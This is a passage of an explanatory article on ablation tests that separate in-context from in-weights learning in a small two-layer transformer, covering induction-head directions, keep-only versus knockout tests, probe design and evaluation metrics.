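# Ablation tests of which circuit produces in-context or in-weights learning in a small transformer

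## In-context learning, in-weights learning and the idea of ablation

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. It can reach a correct prediction in two ways. In-context learning (ICL) means answering from information in the prompt, without changing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from an association that training has stored in those weights. Large language models do both, as do transformers small enough to train in under a minute.

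Researchers use ablation tests to find out which part of a network produces an ability. They delete a part, or everything except that part, and measure what the network can still do. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compare this style of research to neuroscience, where a patient's injury can reveal what the damaged brain region does. Experimenters have much more control over a network, because they can remove exactly one component, put it back and run the same inputs again.

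In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation test on a two-layer transformer with about 50,000 learnable parameters. They found four important patterns in its weights. Three of them reproduce the model's in-context learning when only those three are kept, and the fourth produces in-weights learning when kept alone.

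### From prompt to prediction

A token is one unit of input. In a language model, it is usually a word or a piece of a word. In the model of Musat and colleagues, it is one of 80 abstract symbols, such as *a* or *b*. The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents it. The network then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, so that later layers can tell which token came just before another.

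The sum of these two vectors is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the sequence to which every layer adds something. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) in describing the stream as a shared communication channel, where each component computes something from the current vector and adds its output back. Because the vector is a sum of contributions, a researcher can remove one and keep the others, although later layers will then compute from a changed input.

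Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. A layer contains one or more attention heads, and each head multiplies the residual vector at every position by three learned matrices. With $h_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$, this gives a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a score for how well position $j$ matches what the query at position $i$ selects for. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

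$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

Scores of 3, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so a position with a moderately higher score gets most of the attention. The head averages the values $v_j$ with these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual vector at position $i$. The average includes only positions up to $i$, so later tokens can't influence earlier ones. Standard transformers also contain feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. Musat and colleagues leave these out of their main analysis to concentrate on attention.

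After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector at the final position by an output matrix and takes the dot product of the result with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 80 tokens has a loss of $\ln 80$, or about 4.38. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on the correct token's probability, so two networks that give it the same probability have the same loss, even if they compute it differently.

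### Two routes to the same token

In the sequence "*a b, c d, a* → ?", the network receives five tokens and has to predict a sixth. The commas are only for the reader.

One way to predict *b* is to use the prompt, where *b* followed the earlier *a*. Olsson and colleagues describe the circuit that does this in small transformers, the induction head, which needs two attention heads in different layers. At the second position, where the token is *b*, the first-layer head attends to the previous position and adds a copy of *a* to the residual vector, which then holds both *b* and a record that *a* preceded it. At the fifth position, the second-layer head compares a query built from the current token *a* with keys built from such records. The best match is at the second position, so the head copies *b* from there, and the output matrix turns the copy into a high logit for *b*. The circuit doesn't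 depend on the particular symbols, so after "*u v, c d, u*" the same weights would produce *v*.

The other route does not use the earlier tokens. If *a* and *b* went together throughout training, the output matrix can map the embedding of *a* to the embedding of *b*. The residual vector at the last position already includes the embedding of *a*, the token at that position, so multiplying it by the output matrix raises the logit for *b* directly. A network working this way would also predict *b* after "*e f, c d, a*", where *b* does not appear in the prompt.

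Looking the pair up in the prompt and recalling it from the weights both give *b*, so the answer alone doesn't show whether a network uses lookup, memory or a mix of the two. More test sequences of the same kind would not help, and neither would the loss, because either route can bring the probability of *b* arbitrarily close to 1. The routes give different results only when the prompt contradicts the memorised pair or when one source of information is missing. For example, after "*a d, c b, a*", lookup gives *d* and memory gives *b*.

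Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer an example in ordinary language, using models of three to four billion parameters. The prompt labels a sentence about cold soup and a rude waiter "bar", labels one about an evening with old friends "foo", and goes on like this for a dozen lines. Given a new complaint, the model answers "bar". No training text could have taught it that "bar" means a bad meal, so the link between the label and the kind of sentence must come from the prompt. (The ability to recognise a complaint does come from the weights, which already hints that the two abilities mix in practice.)

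"In-context learning" also has a broader meaning. Olsson and colleagues measure it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which shows how much more predictable text becomes as context accumulates. Many things besides looking up a pair could contribute to that difference, so a result about pair lookup does not necessarily hold for in-context learning in the broader sense.

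### Where the distinction came from

The contrast between in-context and in-weights learning, in these terms, goes back to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). Chan and colleagues wanted to know why language models learn in context without being trained specifically for it, and suspected the statistics of the training data. Their transformers saw eight image-label pairs, followed by a query image to label. The images were handwritten characters from Omniglot, which has 1,623 character classes, and each class kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's class appeared three times in the context, so the network could find the label there or rely on having learned it in training. Because both strategies give the same answer on such data, Chan and colleagues built separate test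 sequences to find out which one a trained network favoured.

The training data strongly affected which kind of learning a network developed. Burstier sequences increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning, as did raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer. In most of the experiments, networks gained one ability at the expense of the other. The exception was training data whose class frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, roughly as with words in a language. With a moderate skew, a single network memorised the ten most common classes and still used the context for classes it had never seen. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, never got above chance on the in-context test with the same kind of training data, so the data cannot be the whole explanation.

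A year later Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran much the same setup for up to 50 million training steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier study. In-context learning appeared and then faded, and in-weights learning slowly took its place. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have shown that the network had changed its way of answering. This is the same ambiguity as in "*a b, c d, a*", but over the course of training.

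Singh and colleagues suspected that the circuits for in-context and in-weights learning compete for room in the residual stream. Networks with a wider stream kept in-context learning for longer, but they may differ in other ways too, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. The experiments used only small transformers trained on images or on clusters of word embeddings. The idea of competing circuits raises the question of which weights produce each ability, which test sequences cannot answer because they show only whether a network has an ability.

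### Circuits and the two ablation tests

A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out a computation. The components can be attention heads, feed-forward blocks, single neurons or, as in the work of Musat and colleagues, particular patterns inside a weight matrix. Li and Subramani treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and define circuits as sparse subgraphs that are "causally responsible for a particular behavior". Seeing a head attend to the right token is therefore a reason to suspect that it belongs to the circuit, but does not prove it, because the head's output might not affect the answer.

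Ablating a component means removing it, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and then running the network as usual. Li and Subramani set the component's output to zero, while Gao and Gao replace it with its average over a set of prompts.

Ablation can test a suspected circuit in two ways. Here $A$ is the set of all removable parts of a network, $S$ is the subset under test, and $m(X)$ is the score on a given set of test sequences when only the parts in $X$ remain. The intact network scores $m(A)$.

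- A keep-only test ablates everything outside $S$ and compares $m(S)$ with $m(A)$. It asks whether the subset is sufficient for the ability.
- A knockout test ablates $S$, leaves the rest of the network intact, and compares $m(A \setminus S)$ with $m(A)$. It asks whether the network needs the subset.

A component can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. If a network has two separate induction heads and either can do the lookup unaided, the score stays high when only one of them is kept. It also stays high when that head is removed, because the other remains. The token embeddings are necessary but not sufficient. The network can do nothing without them, but they cannot find an earlier token and copy its neighbour on their own.

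Removing a part may also damage the network even if that part isn't specific to the ability under study. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks in five language models, using whole heads and feed-forward blocks as the components. Deleting a task's own circuit did about as much damage as deleting another task's circuit. The circuits mattered largely because they contained components that the other tasks also needed.

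Keep-only results are difficult to interpret for a different reason, because a circuit can perform a task well alone without matching the full model's behaviour. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how closely a circuit run alone reproduces that behaviour. With only the three in-context patterns left, the model of Musat and colleagues scored 0.75 on sequences that require in-context learning, close to the intact model's 0.77. With only the fourth pattern left, it scored 0.99 on sequences that require in-weights learning, while the intact model scored 0.22. The fourth pattern can recall memorised pairs, and does so much better alone than the intact model does, so it is a poor description of what the full model does on those sequences.

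Some definitions of a circuit don't make this distinction. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse selection of connections that preserves the target behaviour, within some tolerance, when a fixed baseline replaces all the others. This definition is in effect a keep-only test, and the paper argues that more than one selection can pass it. Being "causally responsible", in Li and Subramani's sense, seems to require more than passing such a test, since a subset that works alone could be capable of a computation that the intact network performs by other means, or that the rest of the network usually masks.

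## Splitting a small transformer's weights into removable directions

To define parts that an ablation test can remove, Musat and colleagues write each trained weight matrix as a sum of fixed matrix patterns, which they call directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient shows how strongly the trained model uses a direction, and setting it to zero removes that direction and leaves the others unchanged. Whole attention heads would be too coarse for this model, which has only two. Deleting the output matrix would end both lookup and recall, because both pass through it.

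### The model and its training data

The model has two attention layers with one head each and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Training changes only three 128-by-128 matrices, which hold 49,152 weights in total. Two of them set the attention scores, one for each head, and the third is the output matrix. The embeddings and the matrices that determine what each head writes stay fixed.

A standard head has separate query and key matrices, but they affect the scores only through their product:

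$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j) = h_i^\top W h_j, \qquad W = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Musat and colleagues train $W$ directly. They also merge the value matrix with the matrix that follows it into one fixed matrix $V^{(\ell)}$ for each layer $\ell$, so a layer computes

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + V^{(\ell)} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

The fixed matrices keep the embeddings and each head's output in separate dimensions of the residual stream, so no head overwrites anything. Token and position embeddings occupy 32 of the 128 dimensions. The first head writes its copies into another 32, and the second head writes into the remaining 64, half for copies of embeddings and half for copies of what the first head wrote. The pseudo-inverse of $V^{(\ell)}$, written $V^{(\ell)+}$, recovers exactly what a head copied.

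The vocabulary has 16 common and 64 rare tokens. The common tokens form eight fixed pairs, which the model can memorise. Rare tokens have no fixed partner and get new random embeddings for every sequence, so anything the weights store about a particular rare token is useless later. Each sequence has nine tokens, four pairs followed by a query, and the model has to give the query's partner. Tokens are rare with probability 0.9, so the model can answer most queries only by looking up the partner in the sequence.

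Each pair also gets a random positional offset, as if an unknown number of irrelevant words stood between one pair and the next. A head can therefore learn to attend one step back within a pair, but not a fixed distance back into another pair.

Musat and colleagues trained the model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD uses a small batch of sequences to estimate how each weight affects the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. They trained for 250 steps, with 256 sequences per step and a learning rate of 0.1. All the ablation results for this model come from one training run with one random seed.

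### Why the expected gradient has so few patterns

The 28 directions come from a theorem about the training data. The task depends on which tokens are paired, not on which tokens they are. If *a* and *b* are a fixed pair and *c* and *d* are another, swapping *a* with *c* and *b* with *d* in every possible sequence produces equally likely sequences, and the correct answers change in the same way. Swapping *a* with *b* has no effect on the data either.

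If the training data has a symmetry, the loss has a corresponding one. *Noether* (2021) gives a short general argument for rotations. If rotating every input maps the training set to itself, then applying that rotation to the network's first weight matrix doesn't change the loss. Musat and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to the attention layers and then to the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight.

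The argument starts with a network whose matrices compare tokens only by whether two tokens are the same or are partners, and compare positions only by their distance within a pair. Relabelling the tokens consistently doesn't change this network's attention scores, and its answer is relabelled in the same way, so the loss stays the same. The gradient for the relabelled sequence is then the original gradient with its rows and columns rearranged to match. Since both sequences are equally likely, the expected gradient over all possible sequences is unchanged by every such rearrangement.

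Very few matrices have this property. With only the pairs {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, the part of the expected gradient that links tokens to tokens must have the form

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} p & q & r & r \\ q & p & r & r \\ r & r & p & q \\ r & r & q & p \end{pmatrix} = (p-r)\,I + (q-r)\,C + r\,J$$

The four diagonal entries are equal because relabelling can turn any token into any other. For the same reason, the entries that link partners all share one value, and the remaining entries share another. $I$ is the identity matrix, $C$ has a 1 wherever the row and column belong to partners, and $J$ is all ones. Musat and colleagues remove the $J$ term by centring the embeddings, shifting them so that they sum to zero. For 16 common tokens, this part of the gradient has 256 entries but can vary in only two ways.

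The argument for positions is similar. Shifting the random offsets rotates the position embeddings, and for pairs of tokens the only patterns that every rotation leaves unchanged are those that compare a position with itself or with the one before it. A shift by half a turn also reverses the sign of every position embedding but leaves the tokens unchanged, so any part of the expected gradient that links a token to a position must equal its own negative and is therefore zero.

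Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of all weight settings that are sums of the allowed directions. The theorem then states that

$$W \in \mathcal{D} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla \mathcal{L}(W)] \in \mathcal{D}$$

where $W$ now stands for all three matrices together and $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \mathcal{L}(W)]$ is the expected gradient. A training step subtracts a multiple of this gradient from the weights. Both terms are sums of the same directions, so the result is too, and a network that starts in $\mathcal{D}$ never leaves it. Such a set is called an invariant manifold.

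### Counting the 28 directions

The symmetries produce four basic patterns. $I^{(t)}$ matches a token with itself, and $C$ matches it with its memorised partner. $I^{(p)}$ matches a position with itself, and $M$ matches it with the previous position in the pair. The number of directions in a matrix depends on how many places in the residual stream it can read from.

| Matrix | Patterns | Places to read from | Directions |
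|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 4 | Only the embeddings, for both query and key | 4 |
| Second attention layer | 4 | Embeddings or the first head's copy, for query and key separately | 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 |
| Output | 2 (tokens only) | Embeddings, the first head's copy, or either half of the second head's copy | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The output matrix has no position patterns because its result has to be a token.

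*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group, proved a similar theorem for a task with no memorisable pairs and found 19 directions. Its items and labels were random vectors from a distribution that looks the same after any rotation. Symmetry under flipping the sign of one coordinate forces the off-diagonal entries of the token part to be zero, and symmetry under swapping two coordinates forces the diagonal entries to be equal, so only multiples of the identity remain. Fixed pairs, which make in-weights learning possible, reduce the symmetry of the data, so $C$ survives as an additional pattern. It adds one direction in the first layer, four in the second and four at the output, which accounts for the difference between 19 and 28.

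### Following a query through α, β, γ and δ

Musat and colleagues tracked all 28 coefficients during training, and only four grew appreciably. A network with just these four directions would have the matrices

$$W^{(1)} = \alpha M, \qquad W^{(2)} = \beta\, I^{(t)} V^{(1)+}, \qquad \bar{W} = \gamma\, I^{(t)} V^{(2)+} + \delta\, C$$

where $\bar{W}$ is the output matrix. The Greek letters name the directions and also serve as their coefficients. The first three make up the induction head.

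In the example sequence "*c d, a b, a*", the answer is *b*. We write $e_a$ for the embedding of *a* and $p_3$ for the embedding of the third position. Here, the token embeddings have length one and are orthogonal to each other, so $e_a \cdot e_a = 1$ and $e_a \cdot e_c = 0$.

1. **α attends to the previous token.** At position 4, where the token is *b*, the pattern $M$ gives position 3 a high score. If α is large, nearly all the attention goes there, and the residual vector becomes $h_4 = e_b + p_4 + V^{(1)}(e_a + p_3)$, where the last term is the record of *a*.
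2. **β matches the query.** At position 5 the current token is *a*. The matrix $V^{(1)+}$ reads the record at position 4, and $I^{(t)}$ compares it with the query token, giving a score of $\beta\, e_a \cdot e_a = \beta$. At position 2 the record is of *c*, so the score is zero. If β were 5 and the other four positions all scored zero, position 4 would get about 97 per cent of the attention.
3. **γ reads out the copied token.** The second head writes $V^{(2)} h_4$ at position 5. In the output matrix, $V^{(2)+}$ recovers $h_4$ and $I^{(t)}$ keeps only its token part, $e_b$. The logit for *b* rises by γ.
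4. **δ maps the query to its memorised partner.** The output matrix also applies $C$ to the embedding of the query itself. If *a* and *b* are one of the memorised pairs, $C e_a = e_b$ and the logit for *b* rises by a further δ. For a rare query, this term is zero in the analysis of Musat and colleagues.

The logits at the last position are therefore the sum of two parts, one that depends on α, β and γ and one that depends only on δ. If attention is sharp and the prompt contradicts a memorised pair, lookup raises the logit of the prompt's answer by γ and memory raises the logit of the memorised answer by δ, so the model outputs the answer with the larger coefficient.

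The pair *a b* comes second in this example because the first pair is a special case. At the first position, the first head can attend only to that position, so it copies the first token into that token's own record. In "*a b, c d, a*", the second head can then match a record of *a* at position 1 as well as at position 2, and the token at position 1 is *a* itself. The formulas give position 1 at least as high a score as position 2, so a network with only α, β and γ would favor *a* over *b*. If queries come equally often from all four pairs, this limits its lookup accuracy to about 0.75, which is what these three directions scored alone. The agreement doesn't prove that the first position causes the errors, but scoring the queries separately by the position of their pair would be a simple check.

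### The keep-only operation as a formula

To remove directions from a trained network, a researcher first has to find their coefficients. Let $\theta$ stand for the three trained matrices and $B_1, \dots, B_{28}$ for the directions. Projecting the weights onto the directions means choosing the coefficients $c_i$ that bring the sum as close as possible to $\theta$, measured by squared differences:

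$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{28} c_i B_i + R$$

$R$ is the remainder, the part of the trained weights that no combination of the 28 directions can express. To keep only a chosen set $S$, the researcher rebuilds the network as

$$\theta_S = \sum_{i \in S} c_i B_i$$

and runs it on the test sequences without any further training. The coefficients in $S$ keep their trained values, and all the others become zero.

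When the output matrix is written in terms of the token embeddings, $C$ picks out the 16 entries that lead from a common token to its partner, and the coefficient δ is their average. A trained network may have memorised some pairs more strongly than others, for instance because they appeared more often in its batches. The projection replaces all 16 entries with δ and puts the differences between them into $R$.

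A keep-only test deletes $R$ along with the directions outside $S$. Keeping only α, β and γ therefore removes 25 directions and everything in the other 49,124 dimensions of the weight space. $R$ can contain leftovers of the random starting weights and noise from SGD, but also computations that the model uses. A knockout test would subtract only the chosen terms, giving $\theta - \sum_{i \in S} c_i B_i$, and would leave $R$ in place.

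Keeping all 28 directions and deleting only the remainder $R$ would show how much $R$ matters. The published ablations of the two-layer model remove $R$ and 24 of the directions together, leaving four, so they can't separate the effect of $R$ from that of the 24 directions. Musat and colleagues did delete only the remainder in two five-layer networks, trained on a task that requires two lookups in a row. With all 1,428 directions kept, accuracy went from 0.938 to 0.953 in one network and stayed at 0.906 in the other. The remainder seems to have contributed little in those networks, although they were trained on a different task and for much longer.

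### What the theorem leaves to experiment

The theorem shows that the manifold is invariant, so training that starts on it stays on it. It doesn't show that the manifold is attracting, which would mean that training that starts elsewhere moves towards it, so it doesn't guarantee that $R$ is small. The manifold could be unstable, like a pencil balanced exactly on its tip, which stays there if nothing disturbs it but falls at the slightest push.

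Ordinary training doesn't exactly meet the theorem's conditions. Random starting weights are almost never on the manifold. SGD also uses the gradient from 256 sequences instead of the average over all possible sequences, so each step can push the weights slightly off the manifold. In their 2025 proof, Muşat and colleagues avoided both problems by assuming that all weights start at zero, which is on the manifold, and that each step uses the full average.

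Musat and colleagues found that the newer model's weights became more aligned with the manifold during training, but they say they have not proved that the manifold attracts the weights. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) proves a result of this kind for networks trained on symmetric data, but only with an extra loss term, absent in plain SGD, that penalises the part of the weights outside the symmetric subspace. Experiments therefore need to measure how close each trained network is to the manifold by comparing the size of $R$ with the size of $\theta$.

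The theorem gives a reason to expect that these 28 patterns capture what training has produced, and that each one corresponds to an operation a person can describe. The ablation doesn't depend on the theorem, because the scores after deletion would be valid measurements of the rebuilt network whichever patterns a researcher used to split the weights.

### The idealisations behind the clean split

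Several features of the model make the directions easy to separate, and most of them are absent from ordinary language models.

The proof assumes that the embeddings of the common tokens are orthogonal, have equal length and sum to zero. These conditions conflict, because orthogonal vectors of nonzero length can't sum to zero. Centring 16 orthonormal vectors leaves a small overlap, with a cosine of −1/15 between any two. The symmetry argument still holds, because relabelling the centred vectors amounts to a rotation, but scores that should be zero become slightly negative. The rare tokens are further from orthogonal, because the embeddings of 80 tokens can't all be orthogonal in 32 dimensions. Random overlaps between rare tokens will add some noise to the matching step.

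Merging the query and key matrices is a milder simplification. Attention scores depend only on the product of these matrices, so a researcher can multiply the two matrices of a standard trained head and project the result. However, training two separate matrices follows a different path from training their product, and the proof covers only the product.

Musat and colleagues call the fixed value maps the main simplification of their analysis. These maps ensure that each head writes into its own empty part of the residual stream, but they require the stream to double in width with every layer. Two layers need 128 dimensions and five need 1,024. At the same rate, a model with 30 layers and one head in each would need more than 34 billion. Heads in real models share a much narrower stream, so reading what one head wrote would also pick up traces of the others, and a coefficient would no longer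 belong to a single operation. For value maps that change during training, Musat and colleagues only sketch how the proof might go.

There is some evidence that the patterns don't depend on these choices. In the 2025 paper, Muşat and colleagues first trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with ordinary query, key, value and output matrices. When they expressed its weights in terms of the embeddings and the heads' copies of them, each layer had one dominant pattern. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the token that the first had retrieved, and the output layer read the token that the second had retrieved. These are the operations of α, β and γ, with some noise.

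The model also lacks feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation, which rescales each residual vector to a standard size. Musat and colleagues argue that the theorem extends to both if their weights have a matching structure. For feed-forward blocks, the argument looks doubtful where it requires the block's nonlinear function to give the same result whether the symmetry is applied before or after it. The function acts on each coordinate separately, so this works for relabelled tokens if relabelling only reorders the coordinates. But a shift in position rotates pairs of coordinates into each other, and the result then generally depends on whether the rotation comes before or after the function. Without a further restriction on how the blocks handle positions, the 28 directions and their clean separation are established only for the attention-only model.

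## Building probes that separate the two abilities

A probe is a set of test sequences that only one ability can solve. A researcher can build one for lookup by using sequences whose answers aren't stored in the weights, so that recall fails, and one for recall by leaving the answer out of the prompt. If a few directions are enough to solve a lookup probe, that is evidence of in-context learning only if the sequences can't be solved any other way.

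### Taking away one source of information

Musat and colleagues make every token in their ICL probe rare. Rare tokens have no fixed partners, so the model can find the answer only in the prompt. For example, the answer after "*r s, t u, v w, x y, t*" is *u*.

Nonsense labels such as "foo" and "bar" also separate the two abilities in ordinary language. When Gao and Gao tried meaningful words as labels, the correct label's lead over the alternative had two parts. One part followed the examples in the prompt and came from the same types of attention head as with nonsense labels. The other followed the meaning of the words and came from outside the circuit. A probe with meaningful labels would have attributed both parts to lookup.

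For the IWL probe, Musat and colleagues make every token common and shuffle the context so that the query's own pair is absent. For example, if *a* and *b* are a memorised pair, the sequence could be "*c d, e f, g h, i j, a*", and only the weights can supply *b*. The lookup circuit stays active without the pair, because attention weights always sum to one. The second head therefore still copies something from the prompt, and γ raises the logits of whatever it copies.

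This description of the probe fits more than one kind of sequence. Shuffling could leave *b* in the prompt after a different token, as in "*c b*", so a network could find the answer in the prompt with some help from memory. It could also leave *a* in front of a different token, as in "*a d*". Lookup would then give the wrong answer, *d*, and the score would depend on whether memory was strong enough to override it. Anyone repeating the experiment should decide which of these sequences to allow.

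A context can also be uninformative when it includes the right answer, as long as it includes the alternatives equally often. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) tests whether models have memorised rows of a table by giving them one copy of the row for each possible label. The equivalent here would be "*a b, a d, a f, a h, a*", where lookup finds four equally good matches and only memory favours *b*. The order of the pairs could still affect the answer, so the paper repeats the test with 48 variations of the context, some of which change positions or add distractors.

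Agreement between a model's answers in two contexts is a weaker sign of memory. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models fine-tuned on tasks such as translation. Its in-weights score is the similarity between a model's answer after randomly chosen examples and its answer with no examples. A high score shows that random examples make little difference, but a model that always gave the same wrong translation would also get the maximum score.

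Probe sequences can also be unlike anything in the training data. If each of the four pairs is independently rare with probability 0.9, about 66 per cent of training sequences contain only rare pairs and about one in 10,000 contains only common ones. In 250 steps of 256 sequences, the model of Musat and colleagues would have been trained on about six all-common sequences and none that lacked the query's pair. A low score on the IWL probe could therefore mean that the unfamiliar context disrupts recall of a pair that the weights do contain.

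### Setting the prompt against memory

A third design uses sequences like "*a d, c b, a*", where lookup gives *d* and recall gives *b*. The data model of Musat and colleagues already has a parameter for how often a common token precedes something other than its usual partner. In their example, "Alan" usually comes before "Turing" in computer science books but sometimes before "Baker". Setting this parameter to 1 in all-common sequences would produce a conflict probe.

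The ICL and IWL probes measure what a network can do when one source of information is missing. A conflict probe measures which source determines the answer when both are available. Suppose one network has γ = 8 and δ = 6, another has γ = 6 and δ = 8, and both get perfect accuracy on the ICL and IWL probes. Only the conflict probe distinguishes them, because the first network answers *d* and the second answers *b*.

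Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, turn this comparison into a score between 0 and 1. They measure a network's error against the prompt's answer, $E_{\text{ICL}}$, and against the answer that the training data implies, $E_{\text{IWL}}$, and compute

$$S_{\text{ICL}} = \frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}} + E_{\text{IWL}}}$$

A score near 1 means the network follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means it follows its weights. The score fell during training when the networks learned to label handwritten characters whose labels never changed, and rose when they learned to predict points on slowly changing sine curves.

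A score of 0.5 on a conflict probe is ambiguous, because a network that has learned nothing also favors neither answer. Conflict probes therefore have to be read alongside the other two probes. They also need sequences on which the two answers differ. If the prompt's labels are chosen at random from two options, about half of them will match the labels stored in the weights, and those sequences can't show which source the network used.

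The result can also depend on the kind of conflict. Yu and colleagues identified attention heads in language models that promote either the prompt's answer or the memorised one. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues later found that heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. So a head that looks like a "memory head" on one conflict probe may not act as one on another.

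Keeping the query fixed and changing only the context can make the comparison cleaner, because any change in the network's response must then come from the context. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) pairs the same query image with three contexts. One contains four images of the query's class labeled 0, another contains four labeled 1, and the third contains none.

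### What guessing would score

A network can guess from the whole vocabulary, a smaller group of plausible tokens, or the prompt, and each kind of guess has its own expected accuracy.

| Way of guessing | ICL probe | IWL probe, with the partner absent from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Any token in the vocabulary | 1/80 ≈ 0.013 | 1/80 ≈ 0.013 |
| Any token of the right kind, rare or common | 1/64 ≈ 0.016 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |
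| The second token of a random pair in the prompt | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 |

A network could score 0.25 on the ICL probe, 20 times the chance level for the vocabulary, by copying the second token of some pair without matching the query to anything. A score therefore has to exceed 0.25 to be evidence of lookup, and the intact model scores 0.77.

On the IWL probe, a network that has learned only which tokens are common would score about 0.063. It could score higher by avoiding tokens it has just seen. If the prompt contains eight different common tokens and the query is a ninth, seven remain, and choosing randomly among them would score about 0.14. Copying from the prompt scores zero, so a score below 0.063 can come from an active lookup circuit that gives the wrong answer.

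These figures change if the partner stays in the prompt. When it is always the second token of some other pair, random copying scores 0.25, slightly more than the intact model's 0.22. So the shuffling method determines whether 0.22 is evidence of any memory. Counting how many wrong answers come from the prompt would help show what the network is doing.

### Accuracy, cross-entropy and logit difference

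The same output can score very differently on accuracy, cross-entropy and logit difference. Accuracy is the fraction of sequences on which the correct token has the highest logit. Cross-entropy depends on the correct token's probability. The logit difference is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. The table compares three invented networks with 80 tokens, each of which gives the same pattern of logits on every sequence.

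| Network | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Lead over the best wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct token 0.1, all others 0 | 1 | 4.28 | 0.1 |
| B: correct token 10, all others 0 | 1 | 0.004 | 10 |
| C: correct token 9.9, one wrong token 10, all others 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.1 |

Network A has perfect accuracy but gives the correct token a probability of only 0.0138, compared with 0.0125 for a uniform guess. Its cross-entropy is only 0.1 below the 4.38 of a uniform guess. Network C has an accuracy of zero, although it narrows 80 tokens down to two and gives the correct one a probability of 0.47. A change of 0.2 in one logit would raise its accuracy from 0 to 1.

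Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about such thresholds in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Several components may each add to the correct logit, but accuracy credits only the one that pushes that logit into first place. They still consider accuracy suitable for confirming a known circuit, since getting the answer right is what matters, but they recommend continuous scores for finding the components.

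Cross-entropy is continuous, but it can't show why a probability is low. The intact model of Musat and colleagues has a training loss of 1.41. A network that spread its probability evenly over the second tokens of the four pairs in the prompt would have almost the same loss, $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and an accuracy of 0.25 if it chose among them at random. But the intact model scores 0.77 on the ICL probe, so its loss must come from correct answers with low probability, wrong answers with high probability, or both. Cross-entropy also changes very little once the correct token has nearly all the probability, even if its logit keeps growing.

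The logit difference avoids this saturation. It also suits the residual stream, where components add their contributions, because a component that adds 2 to the correct logit always adds 2 to the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same contribution could raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the other logits. On conflict sequences, the two tokens to compare are the prompt's answer and the memorised one. With sharp attention, the first logit minus the second should be γ − δ, so a researcher can check the score against the coefficients.

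The choice of measure can change which parts of a network seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) replaced the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. By one ratio of effects, the last token of a fact's subject scored 4.33 with probability as the measure and 1.22 with logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also favors a measure based on logit difference over one that only counts flipped predictions.

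Logit difference can also mislead, by making a destructive ablation look like an improvement. If an intact network gives the correct token a logit of 1 and the wrong token a logit of 4, the difference is −3. An ablation that sets both logits to 0 raises the difference to 0, even though the network no longer favors either token. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

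*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the full model's, so a higher value in a keep-only test doesn't mean a closer match. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures faithfulness more directly because it compares all the output probabilities of two networks and is zero only when those probabilities are identical. For the small transformer, reporting both accuracy and one continuous score would be a reasonable minimum, since each probe takes little compute to run.

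### A strategy that mixes lookup and memory

The ICL and IWL probes assume that a network answers either from the prompt or from its weights. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found networks that needed both the prompt and their weights at once. They were studying why in-context learning fades during long training, using two-layer attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer.

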